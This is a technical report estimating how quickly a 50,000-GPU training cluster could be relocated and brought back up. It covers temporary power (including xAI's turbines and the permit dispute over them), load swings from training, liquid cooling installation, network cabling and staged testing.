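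Fuel cells turn gas into electricity without burning it, so they cause less air pollution and noise. In 2025 the American maker Bloom Energy said it would power an entire Oracle data center within 90 days. This is a vendor's promise, and Bloom didn't give the data center's size in the announcement. Fuel cell modules produce a few hundred kilowatts each, so the cluster would need about 400 of them.

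Batteries only store energy. Running the cluster on them for one day would take 2,900 MWh, or more than 700 of Tesla's container-sized units. They are more useful alongside another source. For example, a site with four hours of storage could accept a grid connection that the utility may interrupt when demand is high. Batteries are also quick to install. In 2017 Tesla finished a 100 MW battery in South Australia within the 100 days it had promised, although much of the work was done before that period began.

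| Source of 120 MW | Wait to obtain it | Delivery and hookup | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing data center, with other users switched off | none | days if the halls suit the racks, otherwise 1–2 months | few sites are large enough |
| Former smelter or steel mill | none for the connection; about 10 months for new switchgear | 2–4 months | new equipment from the substation inward |
| New grid connection | 5–10 years in many places; about a year in Memphis | included in the wait | spare grid capacity nearby |
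| Trailer-mounted turbines | none if rented or seized; 18–36 months if new | 1–3 months | gas pipeline |
| Reciprocating engines | weeks if collected from other sites; a year or more if new | 1–3 months | 50 or more machines to connect |
| Fuel cells | depends on the maker's stock | about 3 months, on a vendor's claim | gas pipeline |
| Batteries | months | about 3 months | supply lasts only hours |

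The hookup times are estimates, apart from those for turbines, fuel cells and batteries, which have the precedents described here behind them.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI has tested temporary generation on a larger scale than anyone else. It deployed more than 400 MW of gas turbines in Memphis in 2024 and 2025, according to the IEA, then scaled them down when the 150 MW grid connection came into service with 150 MW of batteries beside it. The county treated the machines as temporary, and xAI ran them without air permits. In July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15 of them, with a capacity of about 247 MW.

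By then xAI was building Colossus 2 in a Memphis warehouse it had bought on March 7, 2025. Ontiveros and colleagues counted 119 chillers there on August 22, enough to cool about 200 MW. The site had no visible power plant or substation. Opposition in Tennessee had grown, so in mid-2025 xAI bought a former Duke Energy power plant just over the border in Southaven, Mississippi. By mid-September seven 35 MW turbines were running there.

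Those seven turbines could have supplied twice the power that 50,000 GB300s need. xAI was fast partly because it rented turbines. According to the same account, its supplier, Solaris Energy Infrastructure, owned about 600 MW of turbines, and about 400 MW were serving xAI. A second customer would have found little left to rent from Solaris. A former power plant is also an unusually good site, since gas and transmission lines tend to be nearby.

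The permits have been in dispute ever since. Our Tupelo reported that Mississippi's environmental agency told xAI it needed no permits because the generators were "mobile" (attached to trailers) and "temporary" (running for less than 12 months). In February 2026 the civil rights organization NAACP gave notice that it intended to sue under the Clean Air Act. On March 10 the state's permit board voted unanimously to allow 41 permanent turbines, Stribling reported in *Mississippi regulators approve permit for xAI gas turbines in Southaven*. Their combined capacity would be about 1,200 MW, according to the NAACP's comments on the draft permit.

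The NAACP's suit, filed on April 14, alleges that xAI installed and operated 27 turbines between August and December 2025 without the required permits (Jones, 2026, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*). Regulators later put the number of unpermitted turbines at 59 in emails to each other (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*). In June the US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, and the Defense Department called the data center critical to national security (DiGangi, 2026, *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*).

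The court has so far allowed the NAACP's case against xAI to proceed. On October 19 Judge Debra Brown rejected the Justice Department's attempt to end it. She then denied xAI's motion to dismiss, holding that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's air quality plan (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026). Neither ruling decided whether xAI broke the law.

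Our Tupelo reported that the state set dates in July for retiring the temporary turbines, but let 13 of them run past the original 12 months, including three for up to five months longer. The dispute has therefore lasted more than a year, and Colossus 2 has still been able to get power. If a private company could manage this under a friendly state regulator, air permits would hardly delay a national government.

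### Why training upsets a small supply

A generator has to produce as much power as its users draw at every moment. A surplus speeds the generator up and raises the frequency of the supply, and a shortfall does the opposite. A large grid has hundreds of heavy generators turning in step, so one customer has almost no effect on its frequency. Five turbines in a field in Mississippi have much less momentum, so a change in one customer's demand can shift their frequency much more.

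Training is a difficult load to supply because all the accelerators pause at the same moments. When an H100 pauses, its power falls by about 80 percent almost instantly, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper proposing a new power supply for racks. An H100 can draw 700 watts, so if 50,000 of them paused together, their draw would fall by 28 MW in a few milliseconds and rise again moments later. GB300s draw up to twice as much each, so the swing for the same number could approach 56 MW.

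The effect on frequency follows from a short formula. Immediately after a change in load, the frequency moves at a rate of

ΔP × f ÷ (2 × H × S)

where ΔP is the sudden change in power, f is the normal frequency, S is the capacity of the generators and H is their inertia constant, the number of seconds for which their spinning parts could supply full power from stored energy alone. For five 35 MW turbines with H at about 2 seconds, a 56 MW drop moves a 60 Hz supply by 4.8 Hz per second. After half a second the frequency would be more than 2 Hz too high, enough for many generators' safety relays to shut them down. On a grid with 100 GW of generators running, the same drop would be about 0.06 percent of capacity.

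The turbines can't adjust quickly enough to match sudden changes in an AI data center's power demand. The IEA describes a block of one data center whose demand rose from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A typical aircraft-derived turbine changes its output by about half its capacity per minute, so five of them would take 16 seconds to add those 24 MW.

A load that repeatedly rises and falls can also cause problems if it does so at one of the power system's natural frequencies, at which generators tend to swing against one another. The load can then build up a large oscillation. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) analyzes how training could do this. The length of the cycle varies from job to job. *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (2025) works with a main cycle of about 20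 seconds, while *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that the American utility Dominion recorded a cycle of 2.5 seconds and at first mistook it for a fault in the grid's stability.

Dominion also measured a much faster oscillation of nearly 15 cycles a second that lasted about two hours. The data center's owner traced it to the UPS units. Backup equipment can evidently cause oscillations, which is a reason to test the electrical system at full load before the first long training run.

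Batteries solve most of the problem by charging when the chips pause and discharging when they resume, which keeps the load on the generators steady. To level a 56 MW swing, the batteries have to supply or absorb 28 MW on either side of the average. With a 20-second cycle, each half lasts 10 seconds and takes about 80 kWh, roughly what an electric car's battery holds. The number of batteries needed therefore depends on power rather than energy. About 15 container-sized batteries of 2 MW each would cover the regular swings. About 60 would be needed to absorb the excess power if the whole job crashed and the site's load dropped from 120 MW to almost nothing.

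The batteries in an ordinary UPS are a poor substitute because they store only enough energy for a few minutes and aren't meant for repeated smoothing, as *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) points out. Capacitors handle the fastest changes better and reduce battery wear. Nvidia has built some energy storage into the GB300's power supplies and claims that this lowers peak demand by up to 30 percent, so a relocated GB300 cluster would bring some of the storage it needs with it.

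Storage in every rack could absorb the remaining power swings. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins et al., 2026) describes a prototype that kept changes in the supply within a set limit while powering a real training load. It buffers up to 10 kW, and its parts cost $3,500. A GB300 rack would need about 11 of them to cover an 80 percent swing, so the cluster would need about 7,600, with parts costing $27 million. That is cheap compared with the accelerators, but the device is still a laboratory prototype and could not be bought quickly in that quantity.

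An operator without batteries can keep the chips' power draw level by having them do pointless arithmetic while they wait. The IEA notes that this wastes electricity, but it requires no equipment to be delivered, so load swings alone are unlikely to delay a determined state for long. A sudden crash of the whole job would still endanger the turbines, because software that has failed can't be relied on to keep the chips busy.

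### Which delays a government could remove

Legal delays are the easiest to remove. A government can suspend air permits, planning hearings and noise limits by decree, or ask for new legislation if courts object. It can also move a site to the front of the connection queue. In the United States, the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order temporary connections and electricity deliveries in an emergency. If the local grid has 120 MW to spare, these measures could eliminate most of a multi-year wait. If it doesn't, the government can order a smelter or another large user to shut down.

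A government can order a factory to give it the next finished transformer, although this doesn't speed up production. Much of the two-to-three-year wait is time in the order book, and manufacturing probably takes months. The US Defense Production Act lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers'. Five small turbines and three transformers are a tiny share of world output, so the wait might shrink to weeks in a country that makes such equipment or has some in storage. A country that imports all such equipment could seize only what was already on its territory. China is especially well placed for batteries because it has about 99 percent of the world's capacity to make the type most common in large installations, according to the IEA.

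Some of the remaining work takes time regardless of the law. Foundations have to harden, and crews have to lay cable and test every breaker. A gas pipeline faces both legal and physical delays. In 2022 Germany passed an emergency law to replace Russian gas, and a contractor then built a 26 km pipeline to the new import terminal at Wilhelmshaven in about five months. That is very fast for a pipeline, but far longer than moving the racks would take. A state in a hurry would do better to choose a site beside an existing gas line, or to truck in diesel until the pipeline was ready.

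## Removing heat at the new site

Nearly all the electricity that reaches a rack turns into heat, so a site with 50,000 GB300s has to remove about 100 MW of it. Fitting liquid cooling to a building that has none probably takes two to three months, even if every part is already in a warehouse. The owner can do almost all of that work before the racks arrive. Cooling cabinets that release the heat into the room's air could cut the preparation to a week or two if the building has enough air conditioning.

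### From the chip to the outdoor air

Coolant flows through fine channels in the cold plate on each chip, picks up heat and returns through the rack's manifold to a coolant distribution unit. There the heat passes through thin metal walls to the building's water. The two liquids never mix, so the loop that serves the racks can stay small and extremely clean while the building loop runs to the equipment outdoors.

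That equipment comes in three main types. A dry cooler is a large radiator with fans, and it can't make the water colder than the air around it. A cooling tower evaporates some of the water, which works better in hot weather but would use up to 3,500 cubic meters a day to remove 100 MW of heat. A chiller is a refrigerator, so it can supply cold water on any day, but it needs roughly one unit of electricity for every five units of heat it removes, or about 20 MW for this cluster.

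A short formula gives the flow of coolant that a rack needs:

heat = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

The coolant in a GB300 rack has to carry away about 120 kW of heat, and the room's air takes the rest. A typical mixture of water with 25 percent propylene glycol absorbs 3.9 kilojoules per kilogram for each degree Celsius it warms. If it warms by 10°C, the rack needs 120 ÷ (3.9 × 10), or 3.1 kg a second, about 180 liters a minute. The 695 racks together need 2.1 cubic meters a second.

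A rack needs less coolant flow if the coolant warms up more as it passes through. A GB300 rack needs 59 liters a minute when the coolant enters at 25°C, and Lenovo raises this to 71 liters at 30°C. By the same formula, the coolant leaves the rack at about 56°C either way. At 25°C the whole cluster would need only 0.7 cubic meters a second, so an owner whose pipes were too narrow could partly compensate by using chillers to cool the supply.

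### Why older halls can't take current racks

Air carries far less heat than the same volume of water. Removing 120 kW takes 6.6 cubic meters of air a second if the air warms by 15°C, compared with three liters of coolant a second. That much air would pass through the front of a single cabinet at about 18 km/h, and the fans would have to force it past tightly packed parts.

AMD recommends methods other than air cooling above about 45 kW per rack, even in halls that separate hot and cold air. A water-cooled radiator on the back of the rack can raise the limit to 50–80 kW. That might be enough for some H100 racks, but a GB300 rack produces far more heat.

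An older hall may have enough cooling in total. A 7.5 MW hall, the size of those in Meta's GB200 cluster, could hold 750 racks of 10 kW each or 57 GB300 racks. The air conditioning could remove the same amount of heat in either case, but it was designed to spread cold air over 750 racks and couldn't deliver enough to each of the 57.

Liquid cooling solves this problem if the hall has pipes near the racks, but most older halls don't. With the cluster spread over twelve halls, each hall would need a supply pipe and a return pipe for the building loop. Each pipe would be about 30 cm across and hold 70 kg of water per meter. The crew would have to hang the pipes from the roof structure or run them under a raised floor. AMD warns that large pipes there are cumbersome and prone to leaks.

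Preparing the floor would be much less work than installing the pipes. AMD considers raised floors increasingly impractical for racks over 6,500 lb (2.9 tonnes), but a GB300 rack weighs about half that. A crew could reinforce the panels under 57 racks in a few days.

### Installing, flushing and filling the pipes

If the pipework takes 60 person-hours per rack, including a share of the coolant distribution units and the building loop, the cluster needs about 42,000 person-hours. Two hundred pipefitters working 60-hour weeks would finish in three and a half weeks. One to two months is more realistic, allowing for the outdoor equipment and mistakes. Electricians could work on the racks' power supply at the same time. Skilled labor may be the tightest limit. Goldberg, a technology consultant, wrote in 2024 that too few people knew how to install liquid cooling and that it had become the leading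 cause of data center failures. The shortage has probably eased since then, but it is still hard to assemble 200 experienced fitters quickly.

The work is slow partly because the pipes have to be very clean. In Tetra Tech's *John Herboth Discusses Challenges in Commissioning Liquid-Cooled AI Data Centers*, Herboth says the channels in current cold plates require filters that catch particles of five microns, less than a tenth of the width of a human hair. A blockage could ruin a server. *Guidelines for Deployment of Single Phase Technology Cooling System* (2025), by the cooling equipment maker Vertiv, calls for filling stainless steel pipes with argon and a little hydrogen during welding so that the inside doesn't oxidize. It also rules out ordinary plumber's tape on threaded joints because shreds could get into the coolant.

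Before filling the pipes with liquid, the crew tests them for leaks with pressurized gas. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest nitrogen with about 5 percent hydrogen, because a hydrogen detector can then locate any leak.

Next, crews flush the system, usually by circulating detergent for 24 to 48 hours to remove grease and scale, according to Herboth. Vertiv advises against detergents unless the coolant's supplier approves them, since residues can corrode the system. To dislodge debris, Herboth recommends a flow of at least 3 to 6 meters a second in the loops that serve the racks, compared with less than 2 in the building loop. One coolant distribution unit with eight racks normally circulates about 24 liters a second through a pipe 11 cm across. Flushing that pipe at the recommended speeds takes 29 to 58 liters a second, so the crew may need a separate pumping rig. Vertiv wants its own units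 disconnected during flushing anyway, to keep dirt out of their heat exchangers.

The crew then fills the loop from its lowest point, so that air escapes at the top. If the flushing liquid differed from the final coolant, Vertiv advises either refilling the loop within 24 hours of draining it or drying it completely, because bacteria can grow in damp pipes. For another of its liquid-cooled systems, Lenovo specifies purified water with almost no bacteria, passed through a 50-micron filter and treated against corrosion and microbes. Data Centre Review's *How to build reliable liquid cooling systems* recommends continuously measuring acidity, electrical conductivity and cloudiness to check the coolant's chemistry.

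Herboth's last step before the racks go in is to circulate the final coolant for a week and check that the filters don't keep clogging. Gonzalez and colleagues also suggest connecting dummy heaters to test the pumps, controls and leak alarms without risking any accelerators.

| Step | Time | Basis | Possible before the racks arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install pipes and coolant distribution units | 1–2 months for the site | estimate | yes |
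| Test for leaks with gas | 1–2 days per loop | estimate | yes |
| Circulate detergent | 1–2 days per loop | Tetra Tech | yes |
| Rinse and filter | 2–4 days per loop | estimate | yes |
| Circulate the final coolant | 1 week per loop | Tetra Tech | yes |
| Test with dummy heaters | 2–3 days per loop | estimate | yes |
| Test and refill racks that traveled dry | 4 hours per rack, about 6 days for all 695 with 20 filling stations | estimate | no |
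| Run the racks at full load | 2–3 days | CUDO Compute | no |

Cleaning and testing a loop therefore takes about two to two and a half weeks. The site has at least 87 loops, but crews with enough rigs can work on many at once. They can also start on the first halls while fitters are still welding in the last, but they have to keep the two jobs apart because construction dust can contaminate an open pipe.

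A state in a hurry could save a week by skipping the circulation and letting filters in the coolant distribution units catch the remaining debris while the racks run. Each unit has two filters, so a technician can clean one without stopping the flow. However, the filters would need constant changing, and the cold plates would be more likely to get blocked.

Racks shipped filled with nitrogen need extra work on arrival. Gonzalez and colleagues recommend a separate room where technicians check each rack for leaks, flush it, fill it and test it, so that a burst hose can't soak neighboring racks. Since the racks would arrive over several days, most of this work could overlap with unloading. CUDO Compute's *AI hardware installation & maintenance*, a vendor's guide, calls for a full-load run of 48 to 72 hours on realistic training work. Some cooling faults appear only after hours at full power.

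### Meta's two ways of using air-cooled buildings

Meta twice had to fit new accelerators into old buildings, and both times it changed the racks instead of the buildings. In June 2024 Meta said it had kept its H100 servers air-cooled because it "did not have time to change the cooling infrastructure." It redesigned the server's mechanical parts and cooling for 700-watt chips, and had to test the design before deploying it in large numbers. It also moved supporting machines out of the halls to make room for more GPU racks.

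Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) describes some of these 16-GPU racks in Altoona, Iowa, where no water reached the hardware. Fifty thousand H100s at that density fill 3,125 racks. Meta had one of the world's largest data center teams and a strong commercial reason to hurry, so its decision to redesign the server instead of converting its buildings is good evidence that conversion would have been slower. However, Meta had other uses for its buildings, and it didn't publish an estimate of how long conversion would have taken.

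Air cooling was no longer practical for the GB200, so Meta turned to air-assisted liquid cooling. Coolant flows through cold plates and circulates only between the compute racks and cabinets of pumps and radiators beside them. The hall's cold air blows through the radiators and carries the heat to the existing air conditioning. According to Refrigeration and Aircon's *Meta plans shift to liquid cooling for its data centre infrastructure*, this requires no pipes from outside.

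*Meta's Catalina Platform (NVL72)* (Arnold and Bowman, 2025) shows Meta's six-cabinet layout, which has two compute racks in the middle and two cooling cabinets on each side. A controller in each rack regulates coolant flow and reads leak sensors in the trays, the rack and the floor. It only reports a small leak, but shuts off the coolant and power for a larger one.

The design works because it spreads the heat across six cabinets. Ardestani and colleagues budget about 50 kW for each compute rack, so the six cabinets release about 100 kW, or 17 kW per cabinet. Meta's air-cooled H100 racks have a budget of 17.7 kW, so the building has to remove almost the same amount of heat per cabinet as before, even though the chips are much more powerful.

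The main drawback is space, because this layout needs six cabinets in place of one. Fifty thousand GPUs would fill about 4,170 cabinets instead of 695. At 2.5 square meters per cabinet, including aisles, they would take up about 10,400 square meters, or one and a half soccer fields. Lockwood calls the design a reminder of what happens when a company tries to "cheap out on datacenter infrastructure." However, only four of every five extra cabinets are for cooling. The fifth is needed because Meta split the GPUs between two racks for faster network connections.

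The cooling cabinets use about 3 percent as much power as the servers, or 2 MW for the cluster. Meta hasn't published the cabinets' price. Even at $100,000 each, which is a guess, 2,780 of them would cost $280 million. By comparison, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates a total cost of $9.1 billion for the first 110,000 GB200s at xAI's site, which works out to $4.1 billion for 50,000.

An owner moving standard NVL72 racks would need larger cooling units than Meta's. Supermicro (2025) offered 180 kW and 240 kW units for the GB200 that didn't need building water. One 180 kW unit would be enough for a GB300 rack. If each unit took eight person-hours to place and connect, a hundred people working around the clock could install 695 in less than three days. Filling and testing them would take perhaps another week. The hall's air conditioning would still have to remove all the heat, and the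 operator would have to leave most of the floor empty so that enough cold air reached each unit. The units would also have to be in stock, since an order for 695 would probably take months to fill.

### Chillers and warmer water

A site without enough air conditioning needs new cooling equipment outdoors. Cooling 50,000 GB300s and their supporting machines would take about 60 chillers like those at Colossus 2. Rental companies keep chillers on trailers for factories and power stations whose own cooling has failed. The trailer units mainly need level ground, power, and hoses to the building's cooling loop. A crew that connected five a day could finish 60 in about two weeks.

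The amount of mobile cooling equipment available for rent may be a tighter limit. Musk said in a 2025 talk that xAI had rented about a quarter of the mobile cooling capacity in the United States for the first Colossus. If that equipment cooled all of the first 100,000 H100s, which need about 140 MW, the GB300 cluster considered here would need nearly a fifth of the national capacity. A government could requisition that much, but a private company might find some of it already in use, especially in summer.

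Colossus 2 gives the best record of how fast an owner can install permanent cooling. Epoch AI tracks the site using satellite images and company filings, so its dates are approximate. Epoch believes the first 110,000 GB200s were running by about October 19, 2025. xAI then added an array of dry coolers, which was almost complete in mid-January and running by early April.

Colossus 2 still had less cooling than xAI wanted. *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (Tom's Hardware, January 2026) reported 350 MW of cooling capacity, and Epoch AI estimated about 850 MW by mid-June. These figures imply that xAI added roughly 100 MW a month, enough for 50,000 GB300s. Crews, suppliers and designs were already in place there, so a new site would probably take longer to get its first 100 MW.

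Warmer coolant can reduce the need for chillers. In January 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said of the Vera Rubin generation that "no water chillers are necessary," according to Reuters' *Data center cooling-related stocks drop after Nvidia CEO Huang's comments* (2026). Vera Rubin racks accept coolant at 45°C. Dry coolers alone are enough until the outdoor temperature reaches about 35°C, if the dry cooler needs to be 6°C warmer than the air and the coolant distribution unit loses about 4°C when it transfers heat between the loops.

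The GB200 NVL72 already had the same 45°C maximum, according to the server maker QCT (2025). The more important change is that Vera Rubin servers cool everything with liquid. Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* explains that earlier liquid-cooled servers still used air for the parts around the main chips, and those parts need a cool room even when the chips can tolerate hot water. In a GB300 cluster, the racks release about 9 MW into the air, and switches and storage might add as much again. On hot days, a GB300 site with dry coolers would therefore still need about eleven chillers, far fewer than 60.

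Huang's claim also depends on the climate. The head of Motivair, a cooling equipment maker, said that dry coolers could work without refrigeration "in the right location" (Business Today, *Nvidia says its new liquid cooling system can reduce water and energy*, 2026). Memphis regularly gets close to 35°C in summer. An operator there could keep a few rented chillers for the hottest weeks or slow the chips down on hot afternoons.

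### Which racks are easiest to rehouse

Air-cooled H100 racks are the easiest to put in an existing building. They need no coolant pipes, and many ordinary halls could cool them as soon as the power was connected. But the owner has to carry and cable more than four times as many racks as for a GB300 cluster, to get less than half the computing power.

Liquid-cooled H100 racks produce little more than half as much heat as GB300 racks. Their servers are separate machines with their own power supplies, so an owner could spread them over more cabinets to suit a weaker cooling system. Each server would still need coolant, because replacing the cold plates with air-cooled parts would mean rebuilding thousands of servers, and those parts are larger and might not fit.

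GB300 racks are harder to cool because their 72 GPUs have to stay together and need both liquid cooling and cool air. An air-cooled hall can house them with cooling cabinets, but only if it has a lot of spare floor space and air-conditioning capacity.

Vera Rubin racks are the worst fit for an old hall. Each produces up to 240 kW of heat, the full capacity of Supermicro's larger liquid-to-air unit, and needs up to twice the coolant flow of a GB300 rack for the same temperature rise. But at a site with large enough pipes and a mild climate, they are the easiest of the liquid-cooled racks to cool, because dry coolers can remove all their heat. Enough of them to match the computing power of 50,000 H100s would probably produce at most 48 MW of heat, less than the H100 racks do.

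## Reinstalling, cabling and testing the cluster

If the new site already has power, cooling, switches and fiber, a crew could probably have all 50,000 GB300s training one model about three weeks after the first rack arrives. Installing the switches and fiber as well would add two to four weeks. The three-week estimate assumes that the crew installs 70 to 100 racks a day. xAI installed roughly 19 to 26 new racks a day when it built Colossus, and at that pace the job would take five to seven weeks.

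### From the dock to a working rack

Workers unpack each rack, check it for damage, roll it into position and bolt it down. Fitters then connect the coolant hoses, technicians plug in the fibers, and electricians connect the eight power cables. If placing a rack takes six person-hours and connecting its coolant and power takes three, 695 racks need about 6,300 person-hours. Cleaning, inspecting and plugging in the 50,000 links between the GPUs and the network might take another 4,200, at five minutes per link. With 150 people on duty around the clock, the work would take about three days. A week to ten days is more realistic, because the trucks arrive over several days and the crew has to test and refill any racks that traveled dry.

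Operators first reach a newly powered rack through the management network, which is slow and separate from the training network. It connects to a small control computer in every server and switch. Operators use it to check temperatures, install operating systems and update the firmware (the software stored in the devices). They can do this on hundreds of racks at once, so the whole cluster might take a day or two. Spare trays and new switches may arrive with different firmware from the old ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a recent AI model, lists firmware mismatches among the causes of failures.

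The operators then test each rack on its own. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), a guide for companies that rent out GPUs, warns that some GPUs produce wrong results without reporting any error. According to the guide, the most thorough level of Nvidia's diagnostic tool catches about 95 percent of the most common cases. The rest can take a long time to track down.

### A fat-tree network for 50,000 accelerators

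No switch has enough ports for 50,000 accelerators, so large clusters use layers of switches. In the usual design, called a fat tree, each switch in the bottom layer connects half its ports to accelerators and half to the layer above. The links to the layer above therefore have as much total capacity as the links to the accelerators. In principle, all the accelerators can exchange data in pairs at full speed at the same time, no matter how they are paired.

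Suppose every switch has k ports. In a two-layer tree, each top switch can connect to k bottom switches, and each of those serves k/2 accelerators. The largest possible cluster is therefore

k × k/2 = k²/2

A third layer multiplies this by another k/2, which gives k³/4. The switches at Colossus have 64 ports of 800 gigabits per second, or 128 ports of 400. At 400 gigabits per H100, two layers could serve 8,192 GPUs and three could serve about 524,000. A GB300 normally has an 800-gigabit connection, so the same switch has only 64 ports and the limits fall to 2,048 and 65,536. Fifty thousand accelerators need three layers at either speed.

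Meta's power budget would have supported 86,000 GB200s, but other constraints, such as the number of switch ports, kept the cluster to about 83,000, according to Ardestani and colleagues.

In a full three-layer tree, each accelerator needs one link at every level, or 150,000 links for 50,000 accelerators. If each switch has k ports, the two lower layers each need 2N/k switches for N accelerators. The top layer needs N/k because its switches use all their ports for downward links, so the total is 5N/k. Most of the links are optical fibers with an optical module at each end, a plug-in part that contains a laser and converts electrical signals to light and back.

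| | H100, 400 gigabits each | GB300, 800 gigabits each |
|---|---|---|
| Links from accelerators to switches | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Links between switches | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Switches | about 1,950 | about 3,900 |
| Optical modules | about 175,000 | about 300,000 |

The H100 network needs fewer modules because one 800-gigabit module in a switch can serve two 400-gigabit links. The GB300 estimate is close to the 4,000 switches that Meta's GB200 plan implies, but this is partly a coincidence, because Meta divides its switches quite differently among the three layers. The table leaves out the front-end network, which carries training data and checkpoints. At Colossus, this network has one link per server, which would add 6,250 links for 50,000 GPUs.

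The design also determines where each cable goes. Patel and Nishball recommend connecting the eight GPUs of an H100 server to eight different switches. GPU 1 in each of 32 servers connects to one switch, GPU 2 to another, and so on. This reduces congestion because GPUs in the same server don't share a switch when they all send data at once. But if a technician swaps two cables, both links may still work while the network runs slower than it should.

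If mounting and configuring a switch takes two person-hours and laying and connecting a fiber takes 15 minutes, installing the GB300 network takes about 45,000 person-hours. That is nearly two weeks with 150 people on duty at all times, or nearly four weeks with 200 people working 60-hour weeks. An owner that buys a second set of switches can do nearly all of this work before the racks move. An owner that has to reuse the old switches can lay fiber in advance but can't connect most of it until the switches arrive.

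A smaller network would reduce this work. Meta's earlier cluster of 24,000 H100 GPUs had only a seventh of the full capacity between its largest groups of GPUs, according to Patel and Nishball. At that ratio, the top layer would need about 7,000 links instead of 50,000. Training jobs that send a lot of data between groups would run slower, but Meta evidently accepted this tradeoff.

Another shortcut is to put the bottom layer of switches inside the GPU racks, if the racks have room. Copper cables can cover the short distance to the servers and could stay plugged in during the move, so a third of the links would arrive already connected. Patel and Nishball simulated a network of this kind and found considerable congestion, because all the GPUs in a server share one switch.

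### What one bad link does to a training run

If one GPU in a cluster of 50,000 needs 12 seconds for a training step that the others could finish in 10, the others have to wait and every step takes 12 seconds. The cluster loses a sixth of its output, as much as if the operator had switched off more than 8,000 GPUs. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on software for communication between GPUs, describes parts that run slowly as a harder problem than parts that fail outright. A failure is easy to notice, but a slow part can delay thousands of steps before anyone finds it.

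If a link to an accelerator fails, the whole job usually stops. The average time between such failures in a cluster is roughly the average life of one link divided by the number of links. *MCCL* cites an estimate that assumes each link lasts five years, or about 43,800 hours. At that rate, a link fails about every 26 minutes in a cluster with 100,000 links and every 53 minutes in one with 50,000. A failed link between two switches does less harm because the data can usually take another route.

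Measured failure rates from working clusters are similar, even though they include all kinds of faults. Meta's training run for Llama 3 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate per GPU, a cluster of 50,000 would stop about once an hour. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) attributes 78 percent of Meta's interruptions to hardware. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) recorded 17 failures in 55 days on 504 GPUs, which scales to one every 47 minutes on 50,000. Patel and Nishball's figure for the best operators is one failure a week on 512 H100s, which scales to one every 1.7 hours on 50,000.

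A cluster can still be productive at these rates if it recovers quickly. Meta kept its Llama 3 run training more than 90 percent of the time. Recovery time depends largely on how soon the software detects a fault. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a monitoring system that detects a crashed network card in 30 seconds and a lost GPU in 10 seconds. Without it, the job would wait for a timeout of about ten minutes in both cases.

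Recovery can be much slower on hardware that the operators don't yet know well. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators of a new type. In March 2025, when staff restarted jobs by hand, an interruption lasted 2.5 hours on average. By July, automatic detection and recovery had cut this to less than 10 minutes. An owner that moves a cluster can keep using such tools, which may help more than a few hundred extra workers would.

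It would still not be sensible to start a large run on an untested cluster. If faults from the move made interruptions five times as frequent, the job would train for only about 12 minutes between interruptions. If each recovery took 10 minutes, the cluster would spend only 55 percent of its time training, and it would have to repeat some of that work because each restart goes back to the last checkpoint.

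### Testing from one rack to the whole cluster

Operators test small groups first because a large group is almost certain to contain a fault. If a share p of the links is faulty, the chance that n links are all good is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1 percent of links faulty, a 72-GPU rack has a 48 percent chance of having no faulty links, while a group of 512 GPUs has less than a 1 percent chance. Even after technicians have fixed 99 of every 100 faults, the chance that all 50,000 links are good is only about 0.7 percent, so the first test of the whole cluster will probably fail.

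Dust is a common cause of bad links. The core of an optical fiber, the part that carries the light, is only 9 to 50 microns across, so a speck can block much of the signal. Patel and Nishball report that dust from transport and installation often makes links "flap," or repeatedly drop out and come back. Technicians clean the ends of the fiber and occasionally have to look for a deeper fault. If 1 percent of the 150,000 links needed 20 minutes each, 50 technicians could clean them all in 10 hours, though finding the bad links is likely to take longer.

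The usual network tests time the data exchanges that GPUs make during training and compare the results with reference figures. Software settings affect the results as much as cables do. According to Patel and Nishball, an H100 without two particular software packages can use only 80 of its 400 gigabits per second of network bandwidth, while a correctly configured one reaches 391. When a group of trays is slow, the operators can split it in half, test each half, and repeat with the slow half. Finding one bad tray among the cluster's 12,500 would take about 14 rounds. If the operators kept the old site's test results, they could also see which racks had become slower since the move.

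| Test | Faults it can find | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Single rack | bad GPUs, memory and internal connections | 12–24 hours, many racks at once |
| Groups of about 500 GPUs | dirty fibers and swapped cables | 1 day |
| Hall of about 4,000 GPUs | wrong settings and congestion | 1–2 days |
| Network of the whole site | bad links between halls | 2–4 days |
| Whole cluster at full load | slow GPUs and parts that fail when hot | 2–3 days |

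The full-load run can also serve as the final test of the cooling. Patel and Nishball likewise recommend running it for two to three days. They advise against relying on LINPACK, a standard supercomputer benchmark, because it hardly uses the network or the GPUs' memory. A real training job is a better test, and the operator can keep the results if it succeeds.

The first halls can go through most of these tests while the crew is still installing the last ones. The whole cluster would then be ready one to two weeks after the last rack goes in. Leaving out suspect racks instead of repairing them could save several days.

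### How fast xAI built Colossus

The timetable for Colossus is the best public evidence of how quickly a company can install a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. NVIDIA (2024) announced that it and xAI had built the facility and the cluster in 122 days, and that training began 19 days after the first rack rolled onto the floor. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* adds that the company then doubled the cluster in 92 days.

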